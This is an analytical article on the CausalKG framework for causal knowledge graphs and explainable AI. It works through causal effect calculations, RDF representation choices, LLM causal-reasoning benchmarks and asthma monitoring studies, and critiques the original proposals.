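# CausalKG: Utkarshani Jaimini and Amit Sheth's causal knowledge graphs for explainable AI

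## Sheth's case that explanations need explicit knowledge

CausalKG, short for causal knowledge graph, is a framework for storing causal relations and estimates of their strength, so that software can answer questions such as "what if the driver is distracted?" in terms people understand. Utkarshani Jaimini and Amit Sheth proposed it in 2022 in *CausalKG*, a short article in the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. Jaimini was then a doctoral student at the University of South Carolina, and Sheth was the founding director of its Artificial Intelligence Institute. They also call any graph built with the framework a CausalKG.

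### Knowledge graphs, ontologies and causal networks

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. Each link is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Charminar, located in, Hyderabad" or "Hyderabad, located in, India". A program that follows both of these links can work out that the Charminar monument is in India, even though nobody entered that fact.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines which kinds of things and relations a knowledge graph may contain. A medical ontology might include drugs, diseases and a relation "treats" that runs only from a drug to a disease. Software can then accept "aspirin treats headache" and flag "headache treats aspirin" as an error.

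Neither tool involves probability. That comes from the causal Bayesian network, a graph without cycles whose arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. Jaimini and Sheth use the stock example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together because hot weather increases both. The network has arrows from temperature to sales and from temperature to drownings, but none between sales and drownings. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause that can make two variables look causally linked.

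Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all days are hot. Ice cream sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cold ones, and the chance of a drowning is 10% on a hot day and 2% on a cold one. Someone who observes high sales should put the chance that the day is hot at 80%, and the chance of a drowning at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. On a low-sales day, the chance of a drowning is 3.6%. Now suppose the shops give ice cream away, which forces sales up whatever the weather. This is an intervention, written do(sales = high). Forced sales are no evidence about the temperature, so the chance of a drowning is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, the same as if the shops had closed. A table of sales and drownings is enough to calculate that 6% is also the average over all days, but one needs the arrows to know that 6%, and not 8.4%, is the right figure for forced sales.

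### Seeing, doing, imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Jaimini, Henson and Sheth give a sample question for each in *Causal Neurosymbolic AI* (2024). For seeing, the question is what a symptom tells me about the disease. For doing, it is what would happen if I took aspirin for my headache. For imagining, it is whether it was the aspirin that cured my headache.

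The aspirin questions look alike, but a good experiment answers only one of them. In a hypothetical trial, 70 of 100 people who take aspirin lose their headache within the hour, compared with 40 of 100 who take nothing. The trial answers the question about doing by showing that aspirin raises the chance of relief by 30 percentage points. It doesn't show whether a particular person among the 70 would have recovered without aspirin. That is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened in a given case had something been different. Aspirin could have made the difference for as few as 30 of the 70 or as many as 60. If it was 60, aspirin also kept 30 other people's headaches going, which sounds odd for aspirin but less odd for many other drugs. Narrowing the range requires assumptions about how the drug works.

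Jaimini and colleagues place current machine learning on the level of seeing, and hold that explanations improve as a system climbs.

### Why the knowledge has to be explicit

Sheth's case for knowledge graphs predates CausalKG. *Shades of Knowledge-Infused Learning for Enhancing Deep Learning* (2019), which he wrote with Manas Gaur, Ugur Kursuncu and Ruwan Wickramarachchi, identifies a lack of good training data and poor interpretability as obstacles for deep learning. The CausalKG article cites this paper, which proposes knowledge-infused learning as the remedy. Engineers feed facts from an outside source into a neural network that would otherwise learn from data alone, and they can do so at different depths. Shallow infusion works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Semi-deep infusion steers attention, the weight the network puts on each part of its input, or imposes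 constraints on the network. Deep infusion, a new idea in 2019, brings knowledge into the network's inner layers at several levels of abstraction.

Sheth's next argument, about explanation, starts from how a trained network stores what it has learned. In *Semantics of the Black-Box*, Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020) describe a person who writes that others insist they have depression, "even though manic episodes aren't characteristic to depression". Asked whether this person suffers from depression, a pre-trained model answered yes. The correct answer is no, but reaching it requires a clinical fact that nobody can look up in the network's millions of parameters. An attention map shows only which words the model weighted heavily. A current model would probably answer correctly, but its answer would be no easier to trace.

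Researchers have also built tools to explain the predictions of black-box models, including LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions near that input. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features by adding them one at a time and crediting each with the change it makes, averaged over every possible order. Both methods rank the inputs, so a doctor can learn, for example, how much a certain blood value raised the predicted risk.

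Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021) argue in *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI* that such output is poorly suited to domain experts. Reading it takes some grasp of derivatives or perturbations, and importance scores for single words are "of little to no use" to these experts. They want reasons in the concepts of their field, such as those in clinical guidelines for medicine. In the paper's worked example, a system uses domain knowledge to abstract a patient's discharge summaries, interview transcripts and questionnaires to "insomnia", then applies the insomnia guideline to reach a recommendation. Gaur and colleagues give another example from teaching, in which a student fails a question on projectile motion. A graph of which topics depend on which traces the failure to quadratic equations, taught in an earlier grade, which gives the teacher something to act on.

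Sheth and colleagues therefore argue that the system needs those concepts and their relations in explicit form, as in a knowledge graph. They reject knowledge that is only "implied by statistics or a vector representation".

The premise about users is plausible, though the 2021 article supports it with examples and no user study. The move to explicit knowledge is less convincing, because wanting reasons in clinical language does not alone require a graph. A language model can now produce fluent clinical language on request. A graph does let an expert read a triple, ask where it came from and correct it, and the correction persists.

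Sheth's later papers lean more and more on this point. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, grant that systems such as GPT-4 may acquire knowledge structures from data alone. Their complaint is that nobody can reliably evaluate what such a system has acquired. They recommend neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic knowledge, and they grade four ways of building it:

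| Design | Explanations for users | Domain constraints | Continual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress a knowledge graph into the network | Low | Medium | High |
| Compress formal logic into the network | Low | Low | Low |
| Language model hands tasks to symbolic tools | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Neural and symbolic parts trained together end to end | High | High | High |

The top row is a problem for the 2019 programme, because once engineers compress a graph into a network, developers can no longer read its full meaning and have to return to saliency maps and feature scores. Knowledge infusion can therefore destroy the explicitness that was the reason for using a graph. The grades are the authors' judgements. The only measurement they cite comes from a mental-health assistant, where experts' satisfaction reached 70% with the end-to-end design and 47% with a pipeline around text-davinci-003,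 an OpenAI model that was already old by then.

By 2025 the emphasis had moved from understanding to control. Sheth, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymbolic Knowledge-Grounded Planning and Reasoning in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, object to implicit knowledge because it prevents a system from tracking its state explicitly, enforcing rules and validating safety. In their design, a language model drafts a plan, such as one for supporting a 16-year-old student within a protocol and a budget, and symbolic modules check it against a knowledge graph. Sheth, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *C3AN*, extend this to a general recipe for custom, compact systems made of several components, as an alternative to one large model. Sheth has since promoted it as "Small AI". The Secretariat's *India Needs Its Own 'Small AI', Never Mind ChatGPT* (2026) reports a talk to the pharmaceutical industry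 in which Sheth stressed reliability and remarked that consumer AI can tolerate minor inaccuracies. The publisher of Gaur and Sheth (2026), a book on knowledge-infused learning, still opens its description with the opacity of black-box models and promises AI that is "safer and user-explainable".

### True of the domain, silent about the model

Suppose a classifier flags a patient as depressed because the patient's posts mention a clinic. A knowledge graph records that the patient sleeps badly and that insomnia is a symptom of depression. Software combines these facts into an explanation that the patient shows insomnia, which points to depression. The explanation is medically sound but unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer.

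Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually decided, and plausible if it gives people a justification they can understand. Gaur and colleagues draw this distinction and expect explanations to be both, but the usual way of judging explanations from a graph tests only plausibility. Sheth and colleagues wanted domain experts involved in the annotation, supervision and evaluation of these systems. An expert can certify that an explanation is medically sound, but cannot tell from reading it whether the classifier used insomnia or the word "clinic". Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued more generally in 2020 that human judgement of how good an explanation looks does not measure its faithfulness. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none, because it raises trust in a model that is right by luck.

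In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods for explaining deep learning, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) list verifying generated rationales and measuring causal faithfulness at scale among the open problems. They ask researchers to report faithfulness alongside accuracy.

Jaimini and Sheth partly answer this by separating model-based explainability, where they put SHAP and LIME, from domain explainability, which explains a result through causes in the subject area. They use "explainability" to mean the second. This is reasonable when the question is about the world. An investigator who asks whether phone use or a slippery road caused a collision does not care how a neural network works inside, and whether the explanation is right depends on the causal graph. But their definition also includes helping people understand "the cause of a prediction result" and gain trust in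 the model. Domain explainability is not enough for that, because even a true account of what causes collisions gives no reason to trust a network that may have predicted this one from something else.

The objection does not apply when a system reaches its answer by following links in the graph, because those links are a faithful explanation of the answer. The objection partly applies to the 2025 planner, whose symbolic check can faithfully show why a plan passed but not why the language model drafted it.

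### Can current AI answer hypothetical questions?

Jaimini and Sheth also write that current AI algorithms rely on independent and identically distributed data, meaning examples drawn separately from one unchanging source. As a result, they write, these algorithms "cannot infer out-of-distribution or hypothetical, interventional scenarios."

This is right for a program that sees only records of ice cream sales and drownings. More records will not help, because the program will only settle more firmly on 8.4%. Language models, however, learn from people's writing, which contains many clinical trials, accident reports and arguments about what would have happened otherwise, as well as textbooks on how to compute the effect of an intervention. The mathematics of observational data does not rule out learning from these sources.

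Early test results were better than the 2022 claim suggested. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified which of two named variables causes the other with 97% accuracy, and reached 92% on counterfactual questions. The models may have recalled many of these answers, since plenty of people have written about relationships such as that between altitude and temperature. Zhijing Jin and colleagues made recall harder in CLadder, a benchmark from the same year that provides a small causal graph and some probabilities, then asks yes-or-no questions from all three of Pearl's levels. GPT-4 answered about 62% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, and about 70% when the prompt led it through the calculation.

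In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues tested models' reasoning about interventions separately from their reasoning about counterfactuals. They wrote the problems as short programs with hidden values. For a counterfactual, the model must infer the hidden values from what the program did, then change an input and work out the new result. Accuracy fell by 25 to 40% between interventional and counterfactual problems, even for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which were strong models at the time. Reinforcement learning on such code problems improved smaller models, and the gain carried over to word problems in mathematics. This suggests that the models had not been trained enough in this skill, rather than that they were incapable of it. Stronger models have since replaced o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, so the size of the gap applies only to 2025.

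The 2022 claim is therefore wrong about AI in general. It holds for predictors that learn only from observational records, which include many of the hospital and car systems Jaimini and Sheth had in mind. By 2023, Sheth had reached a weaker criticism that still applies to language models. A model may well answer a what-if question correctly, but its user cannot see which causal assumptions produced the answer. In CausalKG, those assumptions are arrows in a causal Bayesian network that somebody had to supply beforehand. The arrows may be wrong, but anyone who knows the field can read them and object.

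## The 2022 proposal and how it works

Jaimini and Sheth begin with a shortcoming of existing knowledge graphs that contain causal facts, citing ConceptNet and CauseNet. ConceptNet is a graph of everyday knowledge that volunteers helped compile, and CauseNet is a much larger graph of causal claims from the web. Both record causation as a single link between two terms, such as "smoking causes cancer". The link cannot represent the strength of the effect or the path from cause to effect, so a program cannot use it to work out what would change if someone intervened.

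### Eleven million causal claims

*CauseNet* (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2020) started from eight familiar cause-and-effect pairs, such as smoking and cancer. A program searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both halves of a pair, extracted the phrasing that connects them, and used that phrasing to find new pairs. The team then ran the resulting 53 patterns over 733 million web pages from 2012. Wikipedia and the web pages together produced 11.6 million links, all with the relation "may cause". The team estimated from hand-checked samples that 83% of the links match the claims in their source sentences.

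Some of the graph's claims are false, including that vaccination causes autism and that homosexuality causes HIV. Two of the ten most productive patterns match the words "associated with", and each yielded more than 690,000 links, so many correlations entered the graph as causes. Because the nodes are words, a chain can also mix different senses of the same word. One of the strongest chains runs from lightning to fire to damage to cancer, presumably because "damage" means burnt buildings in some sentences and injured cells in others.

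Jaimini and Sheth want causal links to join entities instead of noun phrases, which would break that chain. Heindorf and colleagues had considered this and thought it insufficient, since a link from "artery" to "stroke" would not show that the artery must be blocked to cause a stroke. They also wrote that causal reasoning would benefit from the probability that a cause has its effect, and CausalKG supplies a number of that kind. Adding a weight to a false link does not correct it, and makes it look better researched.

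### From a causal network to three effects

The framework has three steps. In the first, users supply a causal Bayesian network and a set of observations from the same field. Jaimini and Sheth use the example of a highway collision. A phone or alcohol may distract the driver, and rain or snow may make the road slippery. Distraction and a slippery road can each cause a sudden lane change, and any of the three can cause a collision with a vehicle in the next lane. People who know about driving draw the network's causal arrows, and the observations are used only to fill in the probabilities.

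The second step adds a small causal ontology whose three classes are treatment, mediator and outcome. The treatment is the cause under study, the outcome is its effect, and the mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. Developers join this vocabulary to the ontology of their field, so that a driving ontology gains statements such as "distracted driving causes sudden lane change". A variable's role depends on the question being asked. A sudden lane change is the mediator between distraction and collision, but it is the outcome when the question is what distraction causes, and the treatment when the question is what causes collisions. The mediator label is therefore not very informative unless the graph also records which treatment and outcome the variable connects.

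In the third step, the framework estimates three effects and stores them in the graph as effect weights. Jaimini and Sheth describe the effects in words. The standard formulas, which Pearl published in 2001, are easier to check. Write Y(x, m) for the outcome when the cause has value x and the mediator has value m, M(x) for the value the mediator takes when the cause is x, and E for the average over all cases. Then:

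- Total causal effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The total causal effect is E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]. The other two formulas each mix two situations. In the direct effect, the cause is on, but the mediator behaves as it would if the cause were off. The indirect effect is the reverse, with the cause off and the mediator behaving as if it were on.

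The following probabilities for the collision example are invented, and leave the slippery road aside.

| Driver | Chance of a sudden lane change | Chance of a collision without a lane change | Chance of a collision with a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not distracted | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Distracted | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

A distracted driver collides with probability 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.098. An attentive driver collides with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019. The total causal effect of distraction is the difference, 0.079.

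The direct effect is how much more likely a collision would be for a distracted driver who changed lanes only as often as an attentive one. The chance would be 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.047, which is 0.028 above the attentive driver's 0.019. The indirect effect is how much more likely a collision would be for an attentive driver who changed lanes as often as a distracted one. The chance would be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.046, which is 0.027 above the same 0.019.

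The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.055, less than the total effect of 0.079, because lane changes are more dangerous when the driver is distracted. A lane change adds 0.09 to an attentive driver's risk and 0.17 to a distracted driver's, a difference of 0.08. Distraction also raises the chance of a lane change by 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.08 gives the missing 0.024. This is the added danger of making the extra lane changes while distracted, which neither of the two imaginary drivers does.

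This matters to anyone who reads the weights off the graph. An engineer might want to know how much a lane-keeping system would reduce risk if it held distracted drivers to the attentive rate of lane changes. The risk would fall from 0.098 to 0.047, a reduction of 0.051, but an engineer who used the natural indirect effect would expect a reduction of only 0.027. The two figures agree only when the causes do not interact, and only then are the direct and indirect effects sure to sum to the total.

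Jaimini and Sheth illustrate the three effects with a total effect of 12.51, a direct effect of 7.06 and an indirect effect of 10.68. The direct and indirect effects sum to 17.74, which is 5.23 more than the total. Interaction could explain the excess if each route made the other partly redundant. But the total belongs to a diagram without a mediator and the other two figures to a diagram with one, and Jaimini and Sheth do not say that both diagrams describe the same system. They also give no units, so the figures are best treated as placeholders. The figures might be percentage points, but they cannot be differences in probability, which never exceed 1.

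Jaimini and Sheth write that they estimate the effects in the driving network from a driving dataset, but they report no estimates. The article also contains no experiments, so it doesn't test whether the effects are right, whether a system drives or predicts better with them, or whether people find the explanations useful.

### What the estimates assume

The calculation above treats differences between distracted and attentive drivers as effects of distraction, which is valid for the total effect if nothing unmeasured influences both distraction and collisions. Alcohol might influence both. In the article's example it acts by distracting the driver, but it also slows braking, so an analyst who ignores it would attribute some of alcohol's effect to distraction.

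Estimating natural effects requires more assumptions. Nothing unmeasured may influence both distraction and lane changes, or both lane changes and collisions. Jaimini and Sheth say that a slippery road influences both lane changes and collisions, so the analyst has to record the state of the road and compare drivers on similar surfaces. A further condition, that distraction must not affect any common cause of lane changes and collisions, is harder to satisfy. Speed could violate it if distracted drivers let their speed drift and speed affects both how often they change lanes and how often they crash. In that case, measuring speed does not generally correct the estimate.

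Researchers could randomly distract half the drivers in a simulator and measure the total effect, but no experiment can directly produce a distracted driver who makes the lane changes that the same driver would have made while attentive. The natural effects therefore rest on an assumption about how those two situations relate, and no data can fully test it. Jaimini and Sheth do not state these conditions, and a user who reads "natural indirect effect: 0.027" in a graph has no other way of knowing that the number depends on them.

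### Fitting a mediator and a weight into the graph

Knowledge graphs on the web commonly use the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard in which every statement is a triple. The triple "distraction, causes, collision" has no room for a mediator or a weight. A second triple, "distraction, has effect, 0.079", records a weight but doesn't link it to the collision. Distraction also raises the chance of a lane change by 0.3, and if the graph records this as "distraction, has effect, 0.3", readers can't tell which number belongs to which outcome.

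The traditional remedy is reification, which adds a node to represent the relationship as a whole and attaches the cause, outcome, mediator and weight to it. Jaimini and Sheth find the result complex and unintuitive, and use RDF-star instead. Olaf Hartig and Bryan Thompson proposed RDF-star in 2014, according to the *RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter* (2025) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the RDF standard. RDF-star lets a whole triple serve as the subject of another triple, so the weight can attach directly to "distraction causes collision". This makes a CausalKG a hyper-relational graph, one whose links carry further information.

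W3C has since been working a modified form of RDF-star into RDF 1.2, a new version of the standard. *RDF 1.2 N-Triples* (2023), an early draft, still allowed a triple to be the subject or object of another triple, but *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) allows it to be only the object. To say something about a triple, one creates a node called a reifier, links it to the triple with the relation "reifies", and attaches the information to the reifier.

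| Method | Triples needed to record the mediator and the total effect |
|---|---|
| Reification with an extra node | link1, treatment, distraction; link1, outcome, collision; link1, mediator, lane change; link1, total effect, 0.079 |
| RDF-star as of 2022 | (distraction, causes, collision), mediator, lane change; (distraction, causes, collision), total effect, 0.079 |
| RDF 1.2 | link1, reifies, (distraction, causes, collision); link1, mediator, lane change; link1, total effect, 0.079 |

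So the extra node that Jaimini and Sheth wanted to avoid has come back, and a graph in their 2022 style would need converting. The benefit is that one triple can have any number of reifiers, which solves what the working group calls the multiple-marriages problem in its minutes (W3C, 2025). A couple who marry, divorce and marry again need two sets of dates for one "married to" link. Effect weights have the same problem. If one study puts the effect of distraction at 0.079 and another at 0.05, RDF-star as of 2022 attaches both numbers and both sources to the same triple, without recording which number came from which study. Using a separate reifier for each study keeps its number and source together.

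RDF 1.2 also separates mentioning a triple from asserting it. *Translating RDF 1.2 Graphs to Property Graphs* (2026) formally states that a triple inside another triple need not itself be an element of the graph. A graph can therefore record a web page's claim that vaccination causes autism without asserting that it does, which would have been useful for CauseNet.

The core document of RDF 1.2 became a Candidate Recommendation on 7 April 2026, the stage at which W3C collects experience from implementers. As of August 2026, the latest full standard was still RDF 1.1, which does not support triples within triples.

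### Statistical, context and domain explanations

Jaimini and Sheth distinguish three kinds of explainability, which follow Pearl's levels of seeing, doing and imagining. Statistical explainability uses only correlation, which in the ice cream example may suggest that ice cream causes drownings. Context explainability adds temperature and raises questions about interventions, such as what would happen to sales and drownings if the weather were cold. Domain explainability concerns counterfactuals. Jaimini and Sheth's examples are whether a new marketing strategy caused the rise in ice cream sales, and whether a lack of supervision near the pool caused the rise in drownings.

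The network of temperature, sales and drownings leaves out marketing and supervision. Jaimini and Sheth expect the knowledge graph to help fill such gaps. A graph that includes pools and lifeguards can suggest supervision as a variable that the network's designer forgot. This is a sensible use of a knowledge graph, but someone still has to add supervision to the network, decide where its arrows go and find data on it.

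For the collision, the corresponding questions are how likely a crash is if the driver is distracted, what would happen if the driver were distracted, and whether phone use or the slippery road was to blame. With the invented probabilities, the answer to the statistical question is 0.098. The answer to the context question is the same if nothing confounds distraction and collisions, but different if alcohol does.

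Jaimini and Sheth claim that a causal network and observational data cannot support interventional and counterfactual reasoning on their own, and that the knowledge graph makes it possible. They are mistaken about interventions, because every effect calculated above came from the network and its probabilities. The graph only stored the results, which is useful because other programs can then look them up under terms the field already uses. They are right that the network is insufficient for counterfactuals, but adding the graph does not make counterfactual reasoning possible.

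### Was it the phone?

The question "Was the collision due to phone usage?" is about one crash, but the stored effects are averages over many drives. As in the aspirin trial, an average may not be enough to determine the cause in a single case.

Jaimini and Sheth, citing David Hume, treat a cause as a necessary and sufficient condition of its effect. Distraction is neither in the invented example, since attentive drivers sometimes crash and most distracted drivers do not. A more workable notion is the probability of necessity, which here is the probability that a driver who was distracted and crashed would not have crashed without the distraction. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how tightly data can bound this probability. Let p₁ be the chance of a crash with the cause and p₀ the chance without it. If the cause is unconfounded, the probability of necessity lies between max(0,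 (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) and min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

On average, 98 of every 1,000 drivers distracted by their phones crash, and 19 would have crashed had they all been attentive. If those 19 are among the 98, distraction made the difference in the other 79 crashes, and 79/98 is 0.81. If the 19 are all different drivers, who would have crashed only if attentive, distraction made the difference in all 98. The answer therefore lies between 0.81 and 1.

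That range is fairly informative only because crashes are rare among attentive drivers. If the chance of the outcome had been 0.5 without the cause and 0.579 with it, the total effect would still be 0.079, but the range would run from 0.14 to 0.86. A graph that stores only the effect cannot distinguish these situations. Jaimini and Sheth also attach conditional probabilities to the nodes, and a program could calculate the range from the right ones, but they do not describe such a calculation.

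Narrowing the range to a single answer requires a structural causal model, which replaces the probabilities on each arrow with an equation. In each equation, a variable depends on its causes and on background factors such as the driver's reflexes or the position of the car alongside. To answer a counterfactual, one first uses what happened in the crash to infer what the background factors probably were, then sets distraction to zero and runs the equations again with the same background factors. Different equations can reproduce all the probabilities in the table and still give different answers about the crash. The answer is 0.81 if the equations imply that distraction never prevents a crash, and 1 if they imply that distraction would have prevented every crash that happens to an attentive driver. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how crashes happen, which the 2022 framework has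 no way to represent.

Jaimini and Sheth's wording, "phone usage or the slippery roads", raises a further difficulty, because the crash may have been due to both. A driver on the phone might have kept control on a dry road, and an attentive driver might have kept control on ice. In that case, removing either factor would have prevented the crash.

### Basic, direct and indirect causes of accidents

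Jaimini and Sheth also connect these causal effects to accident investigation. They match the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects to the basic, direct and indirect causes distinguished in Safety Manual No. 10 of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration.

The manual's causes and CausalKG's effects are similar mostly in name. In the manual, the direct cause is the energy or hazardous material that does the harm. Indirect causes are the unsafe acts and conditions that release it, and basic causes are the management decisions and personal or environmental factors behind those. For a delivery driver's collision, the direct cause would be the force of the impact. The indirect causes would include using the phone at the wheel, and a basic cause might be an employer who expects drivers to answer it. These are different things at different distances from the injury, whereas the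 total, direct and indirect effects in CausalKG all belong to one cause, distraction, and measure how much it changes the risk overall or by a particular route. An investigator who looked up the "direct cause" of the crash in a CausalKG would find a figure for distraction, which is an indirect cause under the manual's definitions.

Jaimini and Sheth misstate one of their own terms, the natural indirect effect. In their example, a driver's distraction leads to a lane change and then a collision, but they say the collision "is not due to distraction". By the definition of an indirect effect, it is due to distraction, because the distraction caused the lane change.

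## Causal relations as data: asthma and driving, 2023 to 2024

The 2022 ontology defines treatment, mediator and outcome as classes of variables, although a lane change can be any of the three depending on the question. *An Ontology Design Pattern for Representing Causality* (Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, 2023) instead ties these roles to individual causal relations. An ontology design pattern is a small template that developers copy into their own ontologies. Jaimini worked on this one during an internship at Bosch, where Cory Henson is a researcher.

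### A node for every causal relation

In the pattern, each causal relation is its own node, in a class named "Causes". The node must link to exactly one treatment and one outcome. It may link to any number of mediators, including none, and it can carry an effect weight. Suppose rain wets the pavement, and the wet pavement becomes slippery. The graph has one Causes node from rain to wet pavement, another from wet to slippery pavement, and a third from rain to slippery pavement. Wet pavement is the outcome in the first, the treatment in the second and the mediator in the third.

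In 2022, Jaimini and Sheth had found extra nodes of this kind complex and unintuitive, so the 2023 paper also has a hyper-relational version in RDF-star, called causalHR. Every node in causalHR is an event, which makes its graph look more like the original causal network. But description logic, the formal language behind many ontologies, can express only some of causalHR's rules, so standard software can check less of the graph. *CausalLP* (2024) uses the causal ontology to predict missing links.

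Allowing only one treatment per relation makes it hard to represent causes that interact, such as phone use and an icy road. A developer has to define a combined event, "phone use on ice", or store two separate weights and lose the interaction. Relations also don't record the order of their mediators. A relation between the rainy season and slippery pavement would list rain, a sprinkler and wet pavement as mediators, without showing that rain and the sprinkler are alternatives that each lead to wet pavement. A program can work this out only if the graph also contains the shorter relations between these events.

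The pattern separates abstract events, such as "patient is coughing", from concrete ones, such as "John Doe is coughing", and links each concrete event to its type. The distinction comes from DOLCE, an older general-purpose ontology. With it, a CausalKG can now record whether phone use caused a particular collision, as well as whether phone use causes collisions in general. The pattern has no rule for determining what caused a particular event. If pollen causes coughing and John Doe coughs on a high-pollen day, the cause may still be a cold.

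### Is causation transitive?

The relation from rain to slippery pavement follows from the other two if causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Jaimini and colleagues assume that it is, but many philosophers disagree. In a standard counterexample, a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive. Few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

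The usual reply is to accept the odd conclusion, as David Lewis did, whose 1973 theory makes causation transitive by definition. On this view, the boulder is part of the causal history of the hiker's survival because it made the hiker duck, and the conclusion sounds wrong because people hear it as a claim that boulders tend to help hikers survive.

The reply suits the wording of Jaimini and colleagues, who say that A "holds some responsibility" for C. But an effect weight is supposed to measure how much A changes the outcome, and the inference can be badly wrong about that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that parents keep a child indoors on 80% of high-pollen days because of the pollen. On those days the child has a 90% chance of avoiding symptoms indoors and a 40% chance outdoors, while on low-pollen days the chance is 90% in either place. Pollen causes the child to stay indoors, and staying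 indoors causes a symptom-free day, so by transitivity pollen causes symptom-free days. Yet the chance of a symptom-free day is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% with high pollen and 90% without it, so the total effect of high pollen is to lower the chance by 10 percentage points.

None of the axioms for the main pattern makes software draw the transitive inference, so a developer can avoid this mistake by estimating the total effect before adding a link from the first event to the last.

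### Pollen, coughing and medication

The paper's health example concerns children with asthma. Three of its causal relations look like this:

| Treatment | Mediator | Outcome | Effect weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollen | None | Coughing | 0.8 |
| Poor air quality | None | Coughing | 0.4 |
| Pollen | Coughing | Taking medication | 0.9 (total effect) |

Another relation runs from coughing to taking medication. Jaimini and colleagues list six questions that such a graph should support, including "What is the probable cause of the cough experienced by the patient?" To answer this, a program would look for Causes nodes with coughing as the outcome, find pollen and poor air quality, and rank pollen first because its weight is higher. That ranking is useless on a winter day without pollen, but the program can use the concrete events to check whether pollen was present near the patient that day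 and rule it out if not.

Another question is how the absence of pollen would affect medication. The program would find the node with pollen as the treatment and medication as the outcome, and read off 0.9. If this is a difference in probability, removing pollen lowers the chance that a patient takes medication by 90 percentage points, so the chance must be at least 90% with pollen and at most 10% without it.

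That reading conflicts with the rest of the example if pollen acts only through coughing. Pollen raises the chance of coughing by 0.8, so even if every coughing patient took medication and nobody else did, the total effect of pollen on medication would be 0.8. Jaimini and colleagues mention no other route when they discuss the example. Real patients have others, since pollen can make a child wheeze without coughing, and some patients use an inhaler before they go outside. Either the network needs a second route or the weights are not differences in probability.

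The paper allows the second possibility. Effect weight is "only loosely defined", and can be a label such as strong, middling or weak, or a number that perhaps runs from 0 to 1. This makes the pattern easy to adopt, but it also makes numbers from different graphs hard to combine. If one hospital stores 0.8 as a difference in probability and another stores 0.8 as a doctor's rating, a program that ranks causes across both graphs will compare two different quantities. A scale from 0 to 1 also can't represent causes that prevent their outcomes, such as asthma medication.

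The example leaves out the effect of medication on coughing. Adding it would create a cycle, which a causal Bayesian network does not allow. The standard solution is to use separate variables for different times, so that coughing in the morning leads to medication at noon, which reduces coughing in the evening. Jaimini and colleagues leave time and provenance (whether a causal link came from experts or from data) to future work. They do not report estimating the asthma weights from patients, and the weights appear to be illustrative.

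### The children behind the example

The example comes from kHealth-Asthma, a project that collected data from patients. For *How Is My Child's Asthma?* (2018), Jaimini, Thirunarayan and colleagues monitored 95 children aged 5 to 17 from Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, each for one or three months. Every child received a tablet for reporting symptoms and medication, a Fitbit for sleep and activity, a meter for lung function and a monitor for indoor air. The team scored each child's asthma control based on symptoms, use of rescue medication, restricted activity and disturbed nights. Of the 82 children with enough data, 37% had very poorly controlled asthma and 38% had well-controlled asthma by this score.

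The score agreed only moderately with the questionnaire that clinics normally use. Both put 28 of the 57 children in the same category, out of three. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the children answered the questionnaire before monitoring began, in some cases at the start of the allergy season.

Among children who took preventive medication on fewer than 30% of days, 38% had well-controlled asthma, compared with 42% of those who took it on at least 70% of days. The small difference could mean that the medication hardly works, or that children with mild asthma skip it because they feel well, which would hide its benefit. A causal network would help an analyst distinguish these explanations, but it would need to include severity as a confounder, and the 2023 example has no such variable.

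In *Determination of Personalized Asthma Triggers From Multimodal Sensing and a Mobile App*, Venkataramanan, Thirunarayan and colleagues (2019) looked for individual children's asthma triggers, using data from the 83 children who completed the study. Pollen appeared to be the main trigger for 10 of the 16 children monitored in spring, and fine-particle pollution for 19 of the 23 monitored in winter. The team counted pollen or pollution as a contributor if it was outside the healthy range on the day of an asthma episode or the day before. This makes it easy to mistake something that is nearly always present for a trigger. Patient A had episodes on 46 days, and fine particles were at unhealthy levels on 41 of them.

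Patient A's records also allow a comparison with the weights in the 2023 example, because monitoring ran from winter into spring. Both columns below cover days with unhealthy fine-particle levels.

| Patient A | Probability with pollen | Probability without pollen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Wheeze | 0.72 | 0.88 | −0.16 |
| Waking at night | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
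| Rescue medication | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

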